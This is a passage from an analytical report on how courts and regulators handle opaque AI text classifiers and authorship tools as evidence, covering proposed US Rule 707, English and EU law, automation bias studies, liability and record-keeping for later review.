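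The committee's papers include examples from the defence side, which are some evidence that the problem isn't hypothetical. The shortage of reported rulings is weak evidence either way, because judges usually rule on reliability only if somebody objects, and a defence lawyer who doesn't know that a language model chose the "key contacts" on a chart has no reason to object. The revised draft's requirement of advance notice matters because the defence would then know there is something to challenge.

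According to the American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, supporters' main reason for the rule is that AI output often functions like expert testimony, so a party shouldn't be able to avoid the safeguards for experts by leaving the expert out.

### What the revised draft says about results nobody can explain

After the comments, the committee considered three new versions and preferred the middle one. It covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general and writes out the four conditions of Rule 702. The party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

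Under the draft note to the rule, if nobody can explain how a neural network reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe the training and by establishing, for example through validation studies, that the process has a low error rate. Measured performance can therefore replace the explanation normally expected, but a police force without good tests would have trouble using an unexplained classifier.

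The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules compares this with human experts who rely mainly on experience. Under the 2000 note to Rule 702, such experts must explain how their experience leads to their conclusion. An experienced examiner often has no measured error rate, so the jury needs the examiner's reasons to judge the opinion. When a program has been thoroughly tested, the jury has its test results to consider.

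The note is less convincing on why some systems are inexplicable. It attributes the problem to a machine that has "developed the ability to program itself". The results of an ordinary fine-tuned classifier are also hard to explain, even though it doesn't program itself. A judge who took the description literally might decide that it didn't apply to BERT.

Judges would also look at whether the training data represents the people in the case, whether independent evaluators have had access to the system, and whether anyone can reproduce its output. Even if Rule 707 never takes effect, a judge can ask an expert these questions under Rule 702.

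Under the preferred version, a party might need an expert to persuade the judge before the trial, yet be able to present the output to the jury without one. The strictest version would have required an expert at the trial as well. The committee acknowledges that a jury can't watch anyone cross-examine a machine and suggests that judges tell jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

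### Where the proposal stands

The committee did not advance the rule in May. Its members agreed unanimously to discuss the preferred version with technical experts and practising lawyers in the autumn. The report for the June meeting of the committee's parent body, the Standing Committee, recommended no action for now. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

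The autumn meeting, held in Boston on 15 October, opened with a panel on deepfakes (Brinsa, 2026, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" their AI rules amid concerns about burdens on litigators and how to define AI. Federal judges will have to manage with the existing rules for at least the next few years.

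Bellin would instead close the gap through the hearsay rule, which generally stops a witness from repeating what another person said outside court. If the definition of hearsay also covered statements by AI, the officer in Bellin's example couldn't simply repeat ChatGPT's conclusion. Some AI output would still be admissible, as some human hearsay is.

The committee doubts that the hearsay rule fits AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. This objection is weak because when a speaker isn't available for questioning, courts usually keep the statement from the jury unless an exception applies. The analogy to hearsay is especially close for a threat classifier, whose scores derive from the judgements of the officers who labelled its training data. But courts that treated its scores as hearsay would still have to decide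 how reliable the system is when they applied the exceptions.

### Authorship analysis

Courts have considered evidence of authorship for longer than they have considered threat scores. In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal court in New Jersey let an FBI agent describe similarities, such as spelling and punctuation, between anonymous writings and the defendant's own. It did not let the agent conclude that the defendant had written the anonymous ones, because nobody had shown that the method was reliable enough. The jury could look at each similarity and decide how much weight to give it.

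A neural network gives a conclusion, often with a measured error rate, but not the list of similarities that a forensic linguist would show the jury. Many forensic linguists think such networks should be kept out of casework for this reason. Others reply that linguists' lists are less informative than they look, because an examiner who searches long enough will find similarities between almost any two texts. A list is informative only if someone has checked how often the same features occur together in other people's writing.

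In 2024, Dana Roemling, Yves Scherrer and Aleksandra Miletić tried to bring the two approaches together in *Explainability of machine learning approaches in forensic linguistics*. They worked on authorship profiling, which estimates characteristics of an unknown writer, in this case which part of the German-speaking area the writer came from. They trained neural classifiers on social media posts and extracted the words that most influenced the classifications. Many were real regional words, which a linguist could check against existing knowledge of the dialects, but the classifiers also relied on place names.

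Place names are good evidence of where the author of a social media post lives, because people often write about their area, but they are poor evidence in a ransom note, whose author may mention Zurich because the money is there or to mislead the police. The explanations were useful here because they showed that the classifier relied on place names, which its accuracy on ordinary posts would not have revealed. They don't show whether the classifier is right about a given note. An expert would have to replace the place names in the note and run the classifier again.

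Later work has moved towards methods that can be both tested and read. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), which the section on error rates mentioned, replaces the content words of a text with placeholders and compares two simple models of what remains, such as function words and their order. One model comes from the suspect's known writing and the other from other people's. Leaving out an average over many reference models, the measure is

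λ = Σ_i log [ P(token i | suspect's grammar) / P(token i | others' grammar) ]

where each probability depends on the few tokens before token *i*. If "which" has a probability of 0.02 after a certain phrase in the suspect's model and 0.005 in the other, it adds log(4) to the total. The explanation is exact, since the total is nothing but the sum of these parts, and an examiner can print the text with each part above its word. The method also did better than a fine-tuned transformer on most of the twelve collections of texts in the study. The total still needs calibration before it means anything as a likelihood ratio.

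When Ghatpande and colleagues tested systems on Japanese blog posts, the best one combined neural networks with countable features. An examiner who wants the strongest result may therefore want to include a neural component that nobody can interpret. A court can ask how much that component adds, because the examiner can run the system with and without it.

### Garrett and Rudin's case for readable tools

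In *The Right to a Glass Box*, the law professor Brandon Garrett and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argue that the government should bear a substantial burden of justifying any black-box tool in a criminal case. They say courts and policymakers have accepted opaque tools because they mistakenly believe that accuracy requires them. If a readable tool performs as well, they argue, the government has no good reason to use an opaque one against a defendant, whose fair trial rights include being able to challenge the evidence.

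They also argue that readable tools make individual errors easier to catch. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, was refused parole in 2016 after a program called COMPAS rated him high risk. He found a wrong answer in the questionnaire behind the rating, but the company kept the formula secret, so he couldn't show how much the error had affected his score. He could have calculated the effect in minutes if the formula had been published.

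However, the case is more about secrecy than complexity. If COMPAS had been a neural network and Rodríguez had been able to run it, he could have corrected the answer and looked at the new score. An opaque tool that the defence can fully access may be easier to challenge than a simple one that the vendor keeps secret.

Morrison and colleagues reply that validation under the conditions of the case is enough. This argument is strongest where those conditions are easy to describe, as they nearly are for telephone recordings of a given language, length and quality. It is weaker for messages among a few people with their own slang, because nobody knows in advance which differences from the test texts matter. An examiner with a readable method can at least see when the total depends heavily on one odd expression and check whether other people in the chat use it.

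Garrett and Rudin's premise about accuracy doesn't hold for every task, and readable models did worse in some of the comparisons in earlier sections. But putting the burden on the government doesn't require the premise to be true in general. The prosecution would have to show that a readable method did clearly worse on texts like those in the case. That could be difficult for authorship, where a readable method has beaten a transformer in published tests.

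### What an expert can truthfully say

A lawyer can cross-examine the person who presents a neural network's result, but not the network itself. A careful expert describes what the program output and how it performed in tests. Most overstatements add a claim about the world, or about why the network produced its output, that this evidence doesn't support. The figures in the table are invented.

| A statement the evidence supports | An overstatement |
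|---|---|
| This version gives the message a score of 0.93. | There is a 93% chance that the message is a threat. |
| Without the word "tonight", the score falls to 0.20. | The program understood that "sleep" meant killing. |
| It made no false attribution in 200 pairs of texts by different authors. | The method doesn't make mistakes. |
| Swapping names changed the result for 2 of 500 messages. | The program pays no attention to names. |
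| The program highlighted these five words. | These five words are the reason for the result. |

If a classifier makes no false attributions in 200 tests, its false attribution rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. A witness who mentions the perfect record should also mention this limit.

Usually nobody can fully explain why a program gave a defendant's message a high score. If a lawyer asks, the expert can say so and describe which changes to the message raise or lower the score. An expert who instead presents a page of coloured words as the program's reasons may sound more convincing, but the other side can then use a second attribution method to produce a different list.

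A lawyer who has access to the tool before trial can prepare better questions. The lawyer can rewrite the disputed message in several harmless ways and see whether the score stays high. With a prompted classifier, the lawyer can also submit the same message 20 times. If the answer is "yes" 13 times and "no" seven times, an expert who reported a single "yes" left out something the jury needed to know. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules suggests that an opponent might attack AI output by showing earlier inconsistencies, much as lawyers do with a human speaker who isn't in court.

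The witness's knowledge also limits the testimony. An officer who took the vendor's two-day course can describe how to run the software and what it displayed. Only someone who has seen the training data and the tests can answer questions about that data, or about whether the tests included messages in the defendant's dialect.

### The English presumption about computers

Under common law, English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Once a defendant produces some such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable.

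Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been operating properly before they could rely on its records. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section because it was burdensome and did little to catch real errors. The repeal took effect in 2000, and the old presumption that mechanical devices were working properly then applied to computers too.

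The Post Office scandal showed the danger of the legal presumption that computers work correctly. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran local post offices were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting, largely because the Horizon accounting system showed money missing from their branches. Horizon had faults that could produce such shortfalls. The defendants needed evidence of those faults to displace the presumption, but the Post Office and Horizon's developer, Fujitsu, held the records. In 2024, Parliament quashed the convictions by statute.

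In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change the presumption. It wanted to separate evidence that software generates from material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. Under this division, a seized message would count as recorded material, while a classifier's threat score for that message would count as software-generated evidence. The presumption was still in force when the consultation closed that April.

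Even without reform, the presumption that a computer worked correctly gives a court no reason to think that a message flagged by a neural classifier is a threat. Horizon went wrong when it failed to do what its designers intended, but a classifier that gives a harmless message a score of 0.93 has usually computed that score correctly from its weights.

If an expert presents the score, the Criminal Practice Directions tell English judges to consider whether the expert's method is valid and whether the expert has properly explained how safe an inference is, for instance in statistical terms. This comes close to Rule 702, and an expert could satisfy it with good test results. The risk is greater when a score enters a case as an ordinary computer record, without an expert to present it. The defence would then have to find evidence of a fault in the program, even though the program has no fault.

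## Human review and the right to an explanation

Agencies often answer criticism of their text classifiers by saying that a person makes the final decision. The Dutch register includes this statement for the threat-to-life model. How much protection human review gives depends on what the reviewer can check.

An officer can read a flagged message and the messages around it and judge it independently. But nobody reviews the messages the classifier discards, so even a perfect reviewer could remove every false alarm without finding any of the threats the classifier missed.

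An officer can find it hard to judge a flagged message independently. If the message is as ambiguous as "He goes to sleep tonight", a score of 0.93 next to it gives the officer a reason to assume it refers to a killing. If the officer then records a threat, the file seems to contain two independent assessments, although the officer may only have followed the score. Researchers call this tendency to defer to a machine "automation bias". Incentives can make it worse, because an officer who dismisses a high score that later proves right looks worse than one who passes on a harmless message.

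The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, examined such problems in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The law firm Fox Rothschild published two summaries in 2025. *12 myths about automated decision making systems per the EDPS* lists as a myth the belief that human supervision stops a decision from being automated. *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* says that reviewers need the authority to override the system without fear of repercussions, and enough information to evaluate its decisions.

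### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An explanation could help a reviewer notice a mistake or make the mistake more convincing, and experiments have found both effects. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people chose an answer, saw an AI system's suggestion and could then switch. When a suggestion with a text explanation differed from their first choice, participants without AI experience switched 76.7% of the time if the suggestion was right and 73.3% if it was wrong. The explanations persuaded them but hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. Participants with AI experience were more selective, switching 51.1% of the time when the suggestion was right and 36.9% when it was wrong.

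*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people follow the AI's predictions more often. Much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that agencies may be misled if they measure success by how often officers agree with a tool.

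An experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, had a better result. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared four kinds of support:

| What participants saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
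| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The columns are related by

accuracy = a · g + (1 − a) · r

where *a* is the AI's own accuracy, *g* is the rate of agreement when it is right and *r* is the rate of recovery when it is wrong. The figures imply that the AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its predictions would therefore have done better by copying every one of them. Those who read a language model's explanations did better than the AI alone, though they still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

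With the same *g* and *r*, people would be more accurate than the AI only if its accuracy were below about 81%. If the AI were right 95% of the time, they would be right only 87% of the time. People might behave differently with a better tool, but a review process that improves the results of a weak classifier could worsen those of a strong one.

Explanations may have worked well for LSAT questions because each question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments on text to work out how much the explanations could add to what people already knew. They added almost nothing when people judged whether a review was positive or negative, so it was unsurprising that people didn't improve much. They added a moderate amount when people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Similarly, an officer learns nothing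 new from seeing "bullet" highlighted in an obvious threat, but might learn something from a pointer to an earlier message with the victim's address.

### Evidence that a reviewer can check

*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes two ways to reduce over-reliance on AI: helping people understand the system and encouraging them to weigh the evidence themselves. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues tried a version of the second approach on legal work in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). A default judgment is a ruling against someone who didn't respond to a lawsuit, so no opponent points out mistakes. The researchers' assistant uses language models to check a case against fixed legal requirements, and supports each recommendation with quotations and tables from the filings.

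In a test with 66 law students, the assistant reduced errors by up to 62% and saved up to 34% of the time, compared with working unaided. The largest gains were on requirements that involved searching many documents. The test didn't include recommendations without citations, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the citations. But the students could check each quotation against the filing without knowing how the language model had chosen it.

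People's ratings of explanations are a poor substitute for such tests. In a claim-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants rated having explanations as more helpful than having none. They reported using the explanations 55.5% of the time when the AI was right and 48.1% of the time when it was wrong, a small difference. Some participants did find errors by comparing the explanation with the evidence.

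Showing people a model's answers can also be a problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which a model had low confidence. The model got 46 right and 76 wrong. Seeing its answers helped people considerably on the 46 it got right, but didn't help meaningfully on the 76 it got wrong. This imbalance didn't appear when people instead worked on parts of the task without seeing the answers. A police force could do something similar by first asking an officer who "he" refers to and what happened earlier in the chat, then showing the model's score only after the officer has recorded a judgement.

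Some evidence also suggests that professionals don't always defer to scores. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, found no sign of over-reliance. The first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, found no effect of the scores. That is reassuring about automation bias, but it also means the scores didn't measurably improve decisions. Judges have much other information about a defendant, whereas an officer with an ambiguous message may have little besides the score.

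In all these experiments, people saw the items they had to judge, so the results provide no evidence about messages that a classifier discards before anyone sees them.

### What a person must be told about an automated decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It also entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading judgment on this phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

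A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the assessment worked. Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and refused to say more because of trade secrets. The score it sent her suggested very good credit, contradicting the result that led to the refusal.

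An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose its formula, the customer's value for each factor, and a year's worth of other scores for comparison. The Court of Justice thought neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, however complex the calculation. For a credit profile, it may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

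A company can't withhold all the information by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. According to the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

The judgment's words "actually applied" mean that an explanation must be faithful, not just plausible, though it need not be complete. A credit agency can often meet this standard by rerunning its model with a higher income and reporting the result. The operator of a text classifier can also rerun it on altered texts and truthfully report the results. But a message has no fixed list of factors, and a few chosen edits can give a one-sided picture of what mattered.

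Highlighted words and written reasons are short and easy to understand, so an operator may be tempted to offer them as explanations without testing whether they are accurate. A regulator who checks only whether people understand the explanation could then approve a false one.

An organisation might try to avoid the duty by adding a human reviewer. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on European data protection law, treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human intervention. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A reviewer who accepts nearly every score may therefore make no legal difference.

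### The directive on police data

The GDPR doesn't apply when police process personal data to investigate crime. The Law Enforcement Directive, a separate law from 2016, covers this work and gives people weaker rights to an explanation. It prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decisions and provides safeguards, including at least human intervention.

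The directive lets people ask for their data, but the information they may receive doesn't include the logic involved in a decision. An explanation of the decision is mentioned only in a recital, the part of an EU law that gives its reasons and isn't binding by itself. Countries can also limit access to protect an investigation. *Dun & Bradstreet* therefore doesn't apply directly to a police classifier.

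If an officer reads a flagged message and decides what to do, the decision usually isn't solely automated. The directive then doesn't require a faithful account of the score or an explanation of the procedure. Current methods can easily satisfy such a limited duty, which is a reason not to treat compliance as evidence that anyone understands the result.

The Court of Justice has treated opacity as a problem in policing. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about screening airline passengers, it ruled out self-learning systems that could change the screening criteria without human review. It warned that people might be unable to find out why a program had flagged them, and so might lose their right to an effective legal remedy. The ruling interpreted the law on passenger data, so it doesn't ban neural classifiers from police work in general. But that law already required a person to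 review every match, and the Court didn't think this review solved the problem of opacity.

### Which police and court uses the AI Act covers

Most of the relevant duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. For the police, Annex III lists as high-risk tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim, work as lie detectors, evaluate the reliability of evidence, assess the risk of offending, or profile people during an investigation. For courts, it lists tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security.

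The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the high-risk categories. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* notes that the guidelines aren't binding but will guide enforcement.

Under the draft, searching, clustering and indexing documents doesn't count as evaluating the reliability of evidence. A police tool that only sorts seized files is therefore probably not high-risk, while one that checks whether a witness's statements are consistent is high-risk. A tool that classifies social media users as possible extremists is high-risk because it profiles people. The same network could therefore be exempt from the high-risk category when it ranks messages, but fall into it if the police average its scores for each sender and rank the senders.

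The threat-to-life model is a borderline case, and the Dutch register doesn't class it as high-risk. The model helps find potential victims, but it scores messages instead of assessing a particular person's risk.

The Commission says that adding a human reviewer can't by itself take a tool out of the high-risk category. A tool in a listed use can escape the category if it does one of four things:

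- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves work that a person has already completed.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing the human assessment.
- It prepares for an assessment without materially influencing it.

None of these exceptions covers a tool that profiles people. Sorting papers into fixed folders can be a narrow procedural task, but the Commission doesn't count scoring them, ranking them or labelling them "less useful" as one. These limits apply only if the tool's use is on the list, so a ranking tool for ordinary document searches may not need an exception.

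The court category covers a tool that drafts a judgment and probably an assistant like the one for default judgments, but generally not an advanced search engine for judges. The draft covers some court-appointed experts, but not experts hired by a party or tools that lawyers use for their clients. Technology-assisted review by a law firm therefore falls outside the court category.

### What the AI Act requires, and when

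The table sets out the main duties for high-risk systems and whether current methods can meet them.

| Duty | What the Act asks for | Must someone explain the single result? | Can present methods supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | Automatic records of events while the system runs | No | Yes |
| Transparency (Article 13) | Instructions covering accuracy, limits and how to interpret the output | Usually not. The instructions must describe any explanation functions the system has | Mostly, through testing |
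| Human oversight (Article 14) | People who can interpret the output, override it and stop the system | Not fully, but they must be able to judge whether to use it | For a readable flagged message, yes. For a discarded one, no |
| Explanation (Article 86) | The system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | Not expressly | The role, yes. The grounds for the score, only in part |

Article 14 mentions automation bias by name. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) quotes the provision's warning about "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Training can make officers aware of the danger, but they need more than awareness to know which scores to doubt.

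Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the right applies even if a human took part in the decision, so it is broader than the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions. EU or national law can make exceptions, and the article does not apply where other EU law already provides the right.

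The police could often meet their duty under Article 86 without explaining how the network works. They could say that a classifier had put a message near the top of a list, and that an officer had judged it a threat because an earlier message gave the victim's address. This covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But if the officer had relied mainly on the classifier's score, this explanation would leave out the main reason for the decision. If the tool discarded a message that could have helped someone, that person might not be able to use Article 86, because there may be no identifiable decision to explain.

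These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the main rules for Annex III systems, including Articles 12 to 14, to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

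The delay covers only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. The right to an explanation has therefore formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed. It is unclear whether anyone can successfully rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

### Who answers for an error

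Data protection law places the duty to explain on the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Under the AI Act, the developer must supply instructions and information about the system, and the agency that uses it must answer the person affected. A police force that builds its own tool may have both roles.

These rules are clearer about who owes an explanation than about who is to blame for a mistake. It seems fairest to hold each party responsible for what it could have checked or changed, which doesn't require anyone to know why the network classified a text as it did.

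A developer who knows a classifier misses most threats in newer slang, but leaves this out of the instructions, should answer for misses the agency couldn't foresee. The agency should answer for its threshold and its decision to leave lower-scoring messages unread. If a real threat scored 0.04 and went unread, no officer decided anything about it, so blaming "the human in the loop" would make no sense. An operator who used the wrong version or changed a prompt without testing it should answer for that.

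The official who signs an arrest request should answer for the reasons in it, and "the system flagged the message" isn't a reason the official can defend. The official should sign only if the message and other evidence justify the arrest without the classifier's score, or if the law permits reliance on the score and its tested error rate is low enough for that purpose.

The reviewing official risks taking all the blame, but may have had no say in buying the tool and no time to check its output. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An agency that gives an official 25,000 messages to review in a day can't reasonably blame that official for the result.

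A revised EU product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers compensation for harm caused by defective products and treats software as a product. A court can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This could help a person injured because of a commercial tool. It is much less useful to someone who was wrongly suspected, because the directive compensates for harm such as injury and damaged property. It also probably doesn't cover a tool that a police laboratory built for its own use.

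### Records for a later review

In its guidance on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) asks for clearly defined and properly documented oversight. For a text classifier, the following records would let someone examine a disputed result later.

| Record | What it lets someone check |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, with its weights or guaranteed access to them | Whether the result can be reproduced, and how it changes when the text is altered |
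| The complete input, including any surrounding messages | What information the classifier had |
| The prompt and output settings, if it is a prompted classifier | Whether different instructions or random choices would change the answer |
| The score, the threshold, and who set the threshold and why | Whether the result was borderline, and whether someone moved the threshold |
| The scores of discarded messages | Whether a missed message was just below the threshold or far from it |
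| The reviewer's decision and reasons, with the time and what the reviewer had seen | Whether the reviewer made an independent judgement |

The AI Act requires developers and users of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, but that minimum is too short for many criminal cases. The London Mining prosecution, for example, collapsed ten years after the investigation began. The Law Enforcement Directive also requires logs, but these mainly record who consulted or disclosed personal data and when, not how a classifier reached a score.

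Storage limits rarely justify keeping fewer records. At 16 bytes per message, the message numbers and scores for 25 million messages take up 400 megabytes, and a model with 110 million weights takes up about 440 at four bytes per weight. Privacy is a better reason to limit the records, since they may reveal what police software inferred about thousands of innocent people. An agency can restrict access to them and delete them once an appeal is no longer possible. If it uses a prompted classifier from an outside company, it also needs a contract that keeps the old version available, because it can't reproduce a result from a saved prompt without the original model.

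An agency can use reviewers' decisions to check their work even before a dispute arises, without explaining any of the classifier's scores. Suppose an independent check finds that 60% of the flagged messages are real threats, but one officer has confirmed 990 of 1,000. If that officer's messages were typical, about 390 of the confirmations were probably wrong.
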